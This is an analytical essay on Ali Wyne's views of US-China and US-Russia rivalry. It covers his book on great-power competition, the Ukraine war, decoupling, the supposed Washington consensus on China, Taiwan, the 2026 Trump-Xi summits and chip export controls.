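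Critics could say that Wyne's eighth principle revives rivalry with China under another name. Kuo told him that Beijing had read President Obama's "pivot" to Asia as military containment, partly because it began with moves such as sending 2,500 troops to northern Australia. Wyne accepted that China would probably see any US shift toward Asia as hostile, but said that Asia's growth and its role in global supply chains would justify the shift even if China were not there.

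### Objections and replies

Elbridge Colby, who helped lead the Pentagon's work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, has made a more disciplined case for the framework than the one Wyne mostly attacks. In *The Strategy of Denial* (2021), he argues that the United States should concentrate on preventing China from dominating Asia, chiefly by being able to defend Taiwan, and do less elsewhere. Used this way, great-power competition is a method of setting priorities, which the Pentagon badly needed after two decades of war in the Middle East that Wyne himself calls a "strategic detour".

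Wyne's warning about competing everywhere does not apply to Colby's version, but he argues from history that such limits tend not to last. During the Cold War, he writes, Washington lost the ability to tell the core of the postwar order from its periphery, because it thought its vital interests were at stake wherever Moscow was active. Responsible Statecraft's reviewer similarly noted that George Kennan had conceived containment mainly for Europe, but it became a global military doctrine within a few years. This history is a good reason to distrust the slogan, but it does not settle how much of the defence budget should go to Taiwan, and Wyne's eight principles do not help much with that.

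Responsible Statecraft, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, praised the book and noted that advocates of restraint had argued for many of the same things for years. Lynch (2023), a researcher at the National Defense University, examined the book more closely in *America's Great-Power Opportunity*, a review for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly. Lynch agreed that competition needs a purpose but found Wyne "unduly tepid" in accepting it as a description of the world. Lynch also pointed out that Wyne occasionally calls the United States the only superpower, which fits poorly with a world of several great powers.

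Lynch thought the Biden administration was carrying out much of Wyne's agenda, but his larger doubt was whether American voters would support it. He cited the historian Walter McDougall, who argued that Americans have tended either to stay out of great-power politics or to crusade. Wyne's patient middle course would require them to live with a grinding rivalry for decades and to compromise with unpleasant partners. By early 2023, some politicians already wanted to stop paying for Ukraine's defence.

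Wyne had largely conceded this before Lynch wrote. Lindsay had asked him whether the public would support a new vision of global order after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and with so many people blaming globalisation for their problems. Wyne called this his "foundational concern" and said that much of what he proposed would be moot if Americans could not reduce their hostility to one another. While he was writing the book, his main worry had shifted from China and Russia to the United States.

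Lindsay, then the Council on Foreign Relations' director of studies, also pressed him on what to do when China misbehaves, noting that some people would say China's pressure on Taiwan was exactly why Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, should go to Taipei. Wyne offered several explanations for Xi Jinping's behavior, including poor advice and overconfidence, but never said whether she should go. She went in early August 2022, and China cancelled several regular military talks with the United States. Wyne had wanted more of those talks, and his seventh principle is hard to apply when the other government cancels them as a punishment.

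Kuo identified what may be the book's deepest problem, which is that it argues American policy should not revolve around China and Russia but spends most of its pages on them. Wyne admitted that he had tried to complete the sentence "America's purpose in the world should be..." without naming either country and had not got very far. He said that any foreign policy has to be partly reactive, because nobody can predict every shock, and that he only wanted American policy to be less reactive.

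The domestic laws of 2021 and 2022 show how difficult this is. Wyne told Tiezzi (2022), in *Ali Wyne on US Foreign Policy*, that President Biden had won three major victories for renewal: a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on chips and science, and $369 billion for clean energy. These are close to what Wyne recommends in the book. But he also said that anxiety about rivals had played an important role in passing all three, and he told Kuo that the chips law was probably more a response to that anxiety than an effort at renewal for its own sake. This suggests that the framework he criticises helped bring about some of the renewal he wanted.

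He replied that fear is one useful tool among many, and that a country should not need China as a reason to repair its bridges. At Carnegie Council he cited the historian Melvyn Leffler to argue that the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe, strengthened the United States against the Soviet Union but could have been justified without mentioning it. That may be so, but Congress passed the plan in spring 1948, weeks after communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and fear of the Soviet Union helped to win votes. Wyne is right that the United States ought to be able to renew itself without an enemy, but he has few examples of it doing so on a large scale.

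### The test of Ukraine

In spring 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, Wyne wrote *Russia and China are Self-Constraining Competitors*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He did not conclude that the invasion had settled the case for the framework, even though a great power had tried to conquer its neighbour and the United States was leading the countries that opposed it.

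He took the invasion as proof of how little Washington can control. The United States had published intelligence about Russia's plans and threatened crippling sanctions, and Russia invaded anyway. He argued that American policy will keep failing if success means preventing every Russian or Chinese provocation.

He also called the invasion self-sabotage. It had united the United States and Europe, revived NATO, reversed German defence policy, cut Russia off from foreign capital and technology, and made it more dependent on China. This was the strongest evidence yet for his claim that Americans overrate their rivals' foresight, since many had imagined Vladimir Putin consistently outwitting the West.

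Wyne had overrated Putin in a different way. He told Kuo that he had not expected an invasion, because it would do Russia so much damage. That mistake should make him take less comfort in self-limiting rivals. A government that harms itself can do terrible harm to others first, and other countries cannot rely on its self-interest to stop it.

Wyne also does not really address the role of other governments. Russia suffered badly because they reacted to what it did, and the resistance China met in Asia was a reaction too. If rivals are "self-limiting" only when other countries push back, then keeping them manageable takes a good deal of reactive policy.

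Wyne warned against complacency. Most countries had not imposed sanctions on Russia, and India wanted to keep buying Russian arms. He called the agreement between the United States and Europe "unity born of shock" and expected it to weaken as the war disrupted food and energy supplies. He urged the allies to use the time they had to agree on aims that would outlast the crisis. By the summer he noted that Russia had softened the sanctions' effect by selling more oil to China and India. He still cited a forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by more than 11 percent that year, but it shrank by less than 3 percent.

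### From interdependence to detachment

The war also affected how Wyne thought about trade. In 2020 he had argued for limited, selective decoupling. In his Asia Policy essay, he asked why two countries that had gained so much from globalisation had come to distrust it.

He wrote that the change in the United States began with the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. The share of national income going to middle-income households had fallen from 62 percent in 1970 to 42 percent in 2020, and by 2016 neither party's presidential candidate would support the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement the United States had promoted. China made this distrust much worse because it was both a military and an economic rival. The Soviet economy had never exceeded 44 percent of America's, and Japan, the economic rival of the 1980s, was a fellow democracy that posed no military threat.

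Chinese leaders also lost confidence in American economic management after 2008. They treated the 2018 tariffs as a "Sputnik moment", a foreign threat that called for a national effort in technology, and Wyne thought the sanctions on Russia had probably been another for China. Russia had spent eight years building what observers called a fortress economy, but it proved weaker than it looked, and China had far more foreign trade to lose.

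Yet the two economies had hardly separated. Trade in goods between them rose from $557.2 billion in 2019 to $657.4 billion in 2021. The American Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed 300 companies and found that 83 percent were not considering moving manufacturing out of the country. One specialist expected only 5 to 10 percent of advanced manufacturing to leave China within five years. Wyne concluded that both governments would find separation much harder than they hoped.

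These figures measure total trade between the countries, but the most serious conflict was over a small number of products. Trade in those products, the most important part, could shrink while the total stayed high. Wyne wrote that the rich democracies had not yet made a unified effort to hold back Chinese technology, although American export controls were already limiting China's most advanced chips. In October 2022, three months after the essay appeared, the Biden administration greatly expanded those controls, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own in 2023.

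He was also too hopeful about the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which the Biden administration launched in May 2022 to show that the United States still had an economic role in Asia. The framework offered no tariff cuts, but Wyne saw some advantage in its loose design, which he thought would protect it from the domestic politics that had sunk the Trans-Pacific Partnership. In November 2023 the administration put off the trade part of the framework after Democrats in Congress objected.

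His description of the rest of Asia has remained more accurate. China's neighbours were dealing with both powers and also making agreements without them. Eleven members of China's preferred trade pact had also joined the American framework, and Japan had rescued the Trans-Pacific Partnership after the United States left.

"The Dangers of Detachment", which Wyne published in Foreign Affairs in 2023, discusses what might happen if the two sides managed to separate. Farrell and Newman had described "weaponized interdependence", in which states that control financial or information networks use them to coerce others. In a passage reproduced in Democracy Digest's *Dangers of detachment*, Wyne warned of "weaponized detachment", in which China and Russia may have less to fear from challenging the West, and more reason to work together, as they come to depend on it less.

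The invasion of Ukraine is mixed evidence for this. Russia attacked while it was selling Europe huge amounts of gas, so interdependence did not prevent the war. But Russia had also spent years preparing for sanctions, and it may have invaded partly because it thought it could withstand them. That would support Wyne, although it would also mean that a government can believe it is detached long before it is. He asked Western governments to manage the risks of both dependence and detachment, an early form of the hope he later placed in mutual vulnerability.

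### A rising or a declining China

In December 2023, Wyne wrote an essay on whether a rising or a declining China was the greater danger, a debate he had been following for at least a year and a half. Some analysts argued that China's power had peaked, or soon would, and that this made it more dangerous. In their view, a China that saw its chances shrinking might attack Taiwan while it still could, whereas a confident China could wait.

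In his Asia Policy essay, Wyne had doubted that Chinese leaders saw their position this way. He relied on the political scientist Andrew Nathan, who found that they believed the West was declining but did not think the balance of power had yet shifted in China's favour. That belief is a reason to be patient. Wyne added that most American strategists did not think China had peaked either, since it had so often defied predictions of a crash.

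The argument about a peaking China depends on what its leaders believe, so slower growth alone would not prove it. But those beliefs can change as growth slows, and Wyne's evidence about them dated from mid-2022. His view of China's prospects was already less favorable in "The Dangers of Detachment", where he wrote that its population was shrinking, its growth was slowing, and it had little chance of dominating Asia. He still expected China and Russia to endure, and he advised the West not to plan for a total victory over either.

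## The International Crisis Group, from January 2024

In January 2024 Wyne left Eurasia Group, which sells forecasts, and joined the International Crisis Group, which campaigns for particular policies. Diplomats and public figures founded the organisation in 1995, after governments had responded late or badly to the wars in Somalia, Rwanda and Bosnia. It is based in Brussels and gets its money from governments, foundations and private donors. Its analysts typically work in or near a conflict, interview the people involved and write reports that end with recommendations. Staff then take those recommendations to officials and the press.

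Wyne does this work in Washington. According to Crisis Group, it includes helping to write recommendations for managing crises between the American and Chinese governments. An undated author page at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still listed him in the post when it was archived in July 2026.

Crisis Group generally publishes its longer reports without individual bylines, so Wyne's part in them is hard to trace. The signed piece it lists is Wyne and Hass (2024), *Questioning the presumption of a US “consensus” on China policy*, an op-ed Brookings published that July. Ryan Hass directs the China centre at Brookings and had written with Wyne before. Wyne's other essays from these years appeared mainly at ChinaFile and the Lowy Institute. He also contributed to Ashford and Lee (2025), *New Visions for Grand Strategy*, a collection from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

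Part of the job is explaining the US-China relationship to people outside Washington. In *China Resurgent*, a September 2025 Stimson podcast, he told Emma Ashford about a visit to Casper College in Wyoming, where a student asked him why America and China dislike each other. Nobody had ever asked him that, and he said he would have to think about it. He told Ashford that part of the answer is that China combines great power with an ideology Americans reject. Americans also dislike North Korea's ideology, but North Korea is too weak to threaten America's position in the world.

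### The China consensus

Much of Wyne's writing since 2024 disputes the claim, known as the China consensus, that Republicans and Democrats in Washington agree on how to deal with China. He first made the case at length in a May 2020 essay for ChinaFile, early in the pandemic, when evidence for a consensus was easy to find. Members of Congress had introduced 62 bills on China since the start of February, and 66 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they viewed the country unfavourably. Wyne accepted that distrust of China was strong and spreading, but he did not think it had given American policy a direction.

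The Trump administration was his best example. Nearly everyone involved regarded China as a rival, but that shared view did not determine which policies they should pursue. Some negotiators wanted China to become more welcoming to American investors, while other officials wanted to unwind commercial ties altogether. The Commerce and Defense departments were considering tighter limits on technology exports, yet Trump had warned in February that overly strict limits would hurt the economy. The government was trying to separate American companies from Huawei, but it was also preparing to let them work with Huawei on 5G standards.

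Wyne returned to the subject with Hass in 2024, after a dispute in *Foreign Affairs*. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Mike Gallagher, who had led the House committee on China, had argued that the United States should try to win its competition with China instead of merely managing it.

Wyne and Hass traced such disputes partly to the argument over engagement that Wyne had taken up in 2019. Critics of engagement tend to want a sharp change of policy, while its defenders are more likely to think open confrontation would do more harm than good. People also disagree about whether China has peaked and what kind of leader will follow Xi Jinping. Those who expect a milder one have less reason to gamble on bringing down the Communist Party.

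Wyne and Hass's most persuasive example was Taiwan. Some experts wanted the United States to promise explicitly that it would fight for the island, while others preferred the existing policy of deterring both a Chinese attack and provocative moves by Taiwan. Wyne and Hass thought this disagreement about how to avoid a catastrophic war was by itself strong evidence against the idea of a consensus.

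The op-ed refutes a consensus of opinion, but policy had been more consistent than it suggests, and for several years the people in charge seem to have agreed on quite a few of the remedies. President Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs and in May 2024 announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars. He also went much further than Trump in restricting chip exports. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban. Wyne and Hass partly concede the point when they write that the debates were more visible in Congress and among outside experts than in the executive branch, where the president and a few advisers have the most influence.

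Independent research gives Wyne some support. A study of American foreign-policy professionals, described in China Focus, combined a survey with 55 interviews conducted between August 2023 and July 2024. It found that they disagreed widely over which policies were appropriate and agreed, at most, that China is a competitor. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, also question the conventional view that Americans have agreed about China for roughly a decade.

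### Trump as the dissenter

After Trump returned to office, Wyne wrote in ChinaFile's *Three Potential Pitfalls of Trump’s Approach to China*, published in April 2025, that the most prominent dissenter from the supposed consensus might be the president whose first administration had done much to create it. That administration's strategy documents of 2017 and 2018 described China as an adversary with global ambitions, but Trump himself complained mainly about China's trade surplus and its export of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and he seemed to see Xi as the head of an impressive company.

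Wyne approved of regular talks between Trump and Xi but expected Trump to have trouble getting much from them. Xi would be suspicious, since he believed any American president would try to hold back China's economy. China was also stronger than in Trump's first term and would demand more, perhaps over Taiwan. And Trump was weakening his own position by imposing tariffs on allies and threatening to take territory from them.

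The second of these warnings came true within weeks. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China cut off supplies of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Trump soon returned to negotiations. Wyne's essay had attributed China's new strength to its technological self-reliance and wider partnerships. It did not mention a cutoff of this kind, which suggests that he had not foreseen China's most effective form of leverage. He later told The Wire China that the administration had underestimated China's leverage.

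Wyne's claim had become stronger by the time of his 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Ali Wyne on the Rupture in the China Consensus*. He said the second Trump administration was undoing the alleged consensus on China that the first had introduced. In his account, Trump now dominated the Republican Party, and officials who saw competition with China as an existential struggle had either left the government or adopted the president's line.

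This complicates the distinction Wyne had drawn since 2020. He had always granted that there was near agreement that China is America's foremost competitor, and held that the disagreement was over how to respond. But Trump also disagrees about the nature of the competition. He does not seem to think the rivalry is ideological or that one side must lose for the other to win. The remaining agreement is therefore little more than a recognition that China is powerful and competes with the United States.

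Wyne sees an opportunity in this. He told Ashford that the lack of a consensus is not necessarily bad, because vague ideas that everyone endorses can lead a country badly astray, as the "global war on terrorism" did. In *Washington's China consensus is breaking*, a December 2025 essay published by the Lowy Institute, he argued that there was now more room for a new approach. One sign was a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, which found that Republicans and Democrats now held distinctly different views on many questions about China.

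He also described how that room could disappear. Trump's successor might decide that the United States was losing a new Cold War and try to regain the lead everywhere. China might overreach, for example by blockading Taiwan, which would put Trump under enormous pressure to respond. If Beijing found new ways to hurt American consumers, Trump might take it personally and give more power to the officials who favour decoupling.

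Wyne wants China specialists to use the years before January 2029 to work out a policy that the next president could adopt. He expects that president to face distrustful allies and a younger public that cares more about affording a home than about winning a contest with China. He describes China as an "enduring but constrained competitor" and still advises the United States not to try to "out-China China", a phrase from his 2020 article with Jessica Chen Weiss. He offers the next president an attitude towards China more than a programme, and leaves open, for example, which tariffs to keep.

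### Asymmetric bargains and mutual vulnerability

In February 2026 Wyne told The Wire China that Trump and Xi were unlikely to strike a "grand bargain" that settled most of their disputes at once, a possibility many commentators were discussing. He expected "asymmetric bargains", in which China would give up less than the United States.

Wyne reasoned that Trump had damaged both main sources of American leverage. The trade war had shown that China could hurt the American economy, and Trump's attacks on allies had made it harder to organise joint pressure. Trump also needed calm before the midterm elections, since another rupture could raise prices. Xi had reason to get what he could from a deal in the next three years or so, because he could hardly expect a future president to call him a friend, speak of the two countries as a "G2" and quarrel so openly with America's allies.

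Wyne thought Xi would flatter Trump as well as threaten him. At their October 2025 meeting in South Korea, Xi had praised Trump's interest in world peace. Wyne could imagine Xi offering Trump a place in history as the man who did most to prevent a war over Taiwan, in return for less American support for the island. He could also imagine Trump asking Congress to accept Chinese investment in car and battery factories.

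Two months later, in the April podcast with Bateman, Wyne advised Trump to make the trade truce from South Korea firmer and then expand it. Nuclear weapons and conventional forces had long made the two countries militarily vulnerable to each other. He thought the trade war had at least shown both governments that they could also badly damage each other's economies, and he hoped this mutual vulnerability would restrain them.

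Jon Bateman, his host, objected that a policy of easing tensions assumes the present relationship is acceptable. If it is not, he said, a truce preserves an arrangement that harms the United States, and Americans might later regret having propped up China before a war over Taiwan. Wyne agreed that the present relationship was not acceptable. He said mutual vulnerability was "just a foundation", and the two countries would still have to change their economic relationship and work through their strategic disputes.

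That answers the charge of complacency, but not the harder part of Bateman's objection, about whether time favours the United States. Wyne himself has given reasons to doubt that it does. In his Lowy Institute essay he wrote that reducing American dependence on Chinese rare earths would probably take decades. He had also told Ashford that a China with an "economic force field" around it might take more military risks in 10 or 20 years, a version of the "weaponized detachment" he described in 2023. If China becomes less vulnerable faster than the United States does, the restraint will become one-sided. His proposal therefore depends on what Washington does during the truce, and he has said more about domestic renewal in general than about which dependencies to reduce first.

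### Taiwan

Wyne wants to keep strategic ambiguity, the United States' practice of not saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. He told Bateman and Wyne's listeners that it restrains both sides by making each assume the worst. China should expect devastating retaliation if it invades, and Taiwan should fear that, if it declares independence and China attacks, American help will be weak or will not come at all.

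He conceded that the policy was "creaking" and that keeping it meant putting off the problem, but it had lasted more than four decades and he saw no safer choice. A promise to defend Taiwan could look to Beijing like support for independence, while a refusal could invite an attack.

Trump makes this policy harder to sustain. Ambiguity deters China only while Beijing believes that the United States might well fight. In an April 2025 essay for ChinaFile, Wyne collected statements by Trump that could weaken that belief. Trump had said in 2019 that the United States would be too far away to help, and in 2024 that Taiwan "doesn't give us anything". When the chipmaker TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, Trump said it would leave America with a large part of the business if something happened to the island. In 2026 Wyne worried that Trump talks about Taiwan differently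 from his secretaries of state and defence. Such mixed messages may persuade Beijing that the president would not act, even though they can sound like ambiguity.

Bateman pressed Wyne on whether the cost of a war would prevent one. Russia, Hamas, Israel and the United States had all recently started wars, he said, and arguably none would end up better off. Wyne answered that policymakers should be students of history and not its prisoners. He was especially worried that people in Washington had begun to ask when a war with China would come instead of whether it would, because governments that think war is inevitable are tempted to strike first. That is a good reason to resist fatalism, but it doesn't answer Bateman's point that leaders who don't think war is inevitable still start ruinous wars because they underestimate the cost.

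### The summits of 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, after the war in Iran had delayed the trip. Wyne discussed the results with Kaiser Kuo on Sinica about a day after Trump left. Kuo listed an order for about 200 Boeing aircraft, renewed imports of American beef and an extension of the trade truce. Xi also proposed a new description of the relationship, "constructive strategic stability".

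Wyne had expected few concrete results from Trump's 2026 visit to China and saw no major breakthrough. He found it revealing mainly about the balance between the two countries. He recalled that when Trump visited in November 2017, his hosts had worked hard to convince him that Xi was his equal. The episode notes summarise Wyne's view of the 2026 visit as Trump's "stumble into a more sober appreciation of Chinese power".

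China specialists disagreed about the new phrase. Some read it as committing both governments to restraint, which would be close to what Wyne had hoped for in April. Others were more suspicious, because Beijing could use it to accuse Washington of breaking the agreement whenever the United States sold arms to Taiwan or restricted exports. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, lent some support to the suspicious reading when he said after the talks that the United States "does not accept" Taiwanese independence. American officials normally make the weaker statement that they do not support it.

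Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) counted Trump's remarks on Taiwan and his acceptance of the phrase as gains for China. This fits Wyne's forecast of asymmetric bargains fairly well. China bought aircraft and beef, which it can use, and received political language it had wanted. But both countries benefited from the truce, and Kuo saw no dramatic change in the American position on Taiwan.

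Xi travelled to Washington that September for his third meeting with Trump in less than a year. In Responsible Statecraft's *Trump and Xi meet on a 'rotting' diplomatic foundation* (2026), Jake Werner, a China specialist who favours closer diplomacy, called the calm between them "a dangerous illusion". Werner agreed that a "balance of economic terror" had helped to stop the trade war, but thought it was making both governments complacent while pressure built up. His criticism is more awkward for Wyne than a hawk's would be, because the two want much the same thing. Werner was also describing a case in which mutual vulnerability had led to restraint but not to the negotiations that were supposed to follow.

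### Chips and AI

Wyne has commented little in public on artificial intelligence. His comments follow from his work on China and mostly concern export controls on advanced chips, which companies need to train and run the most capable AI systems. The Biden administration had spent years persuading Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment, to join its controls on China. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

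Wyne told The Wire China that this reversal would make an allied system of controls difficult, if not impossible, to rebuild. The United States would be asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up machinery sales while American companies profited from selling chips. Even if a later president restored the American limits, those governments would have to wonder how long the limits would last.

Wyne had never strongly believed in the controls. In his Lowy Institute essay two months earlier, he had quoted Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, who argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese innovation by making chips scarce. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had enforced them under Biden, acknowledged that Huawei was "stronger than ever". Someone who doubts a policy can still think it foolish to abandon it for little in return, especially when allies have paid part of the cost.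 But Wyne has not said clearly whether he would restore the old limits. His doubts also weaken his February argument, because losing the allied system matters less than he suggested if the controls mainly help Chinese companies improve.

He has openly acknowledged underestimating Chinese technology. He told Ashford that he had first believed China could not innovate, and had later believed it could do so only with stolen intellectual property. By 2025 he considered both views untenable, since China led the world in many important technologies.

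His recent comments on defence have dealt more with supplies and deployments than with new weapons. He has warned that a cut-off of rare earths could halt American arms production, and he criticised the decision to move parts of a missile-defence system from South Korea to the Middle East during the war in Iran. He addressed AI more directly in the May 2026 Sinica episode, discussing with Kuo whether it could become a lasting basis for cooperation between the two governments.
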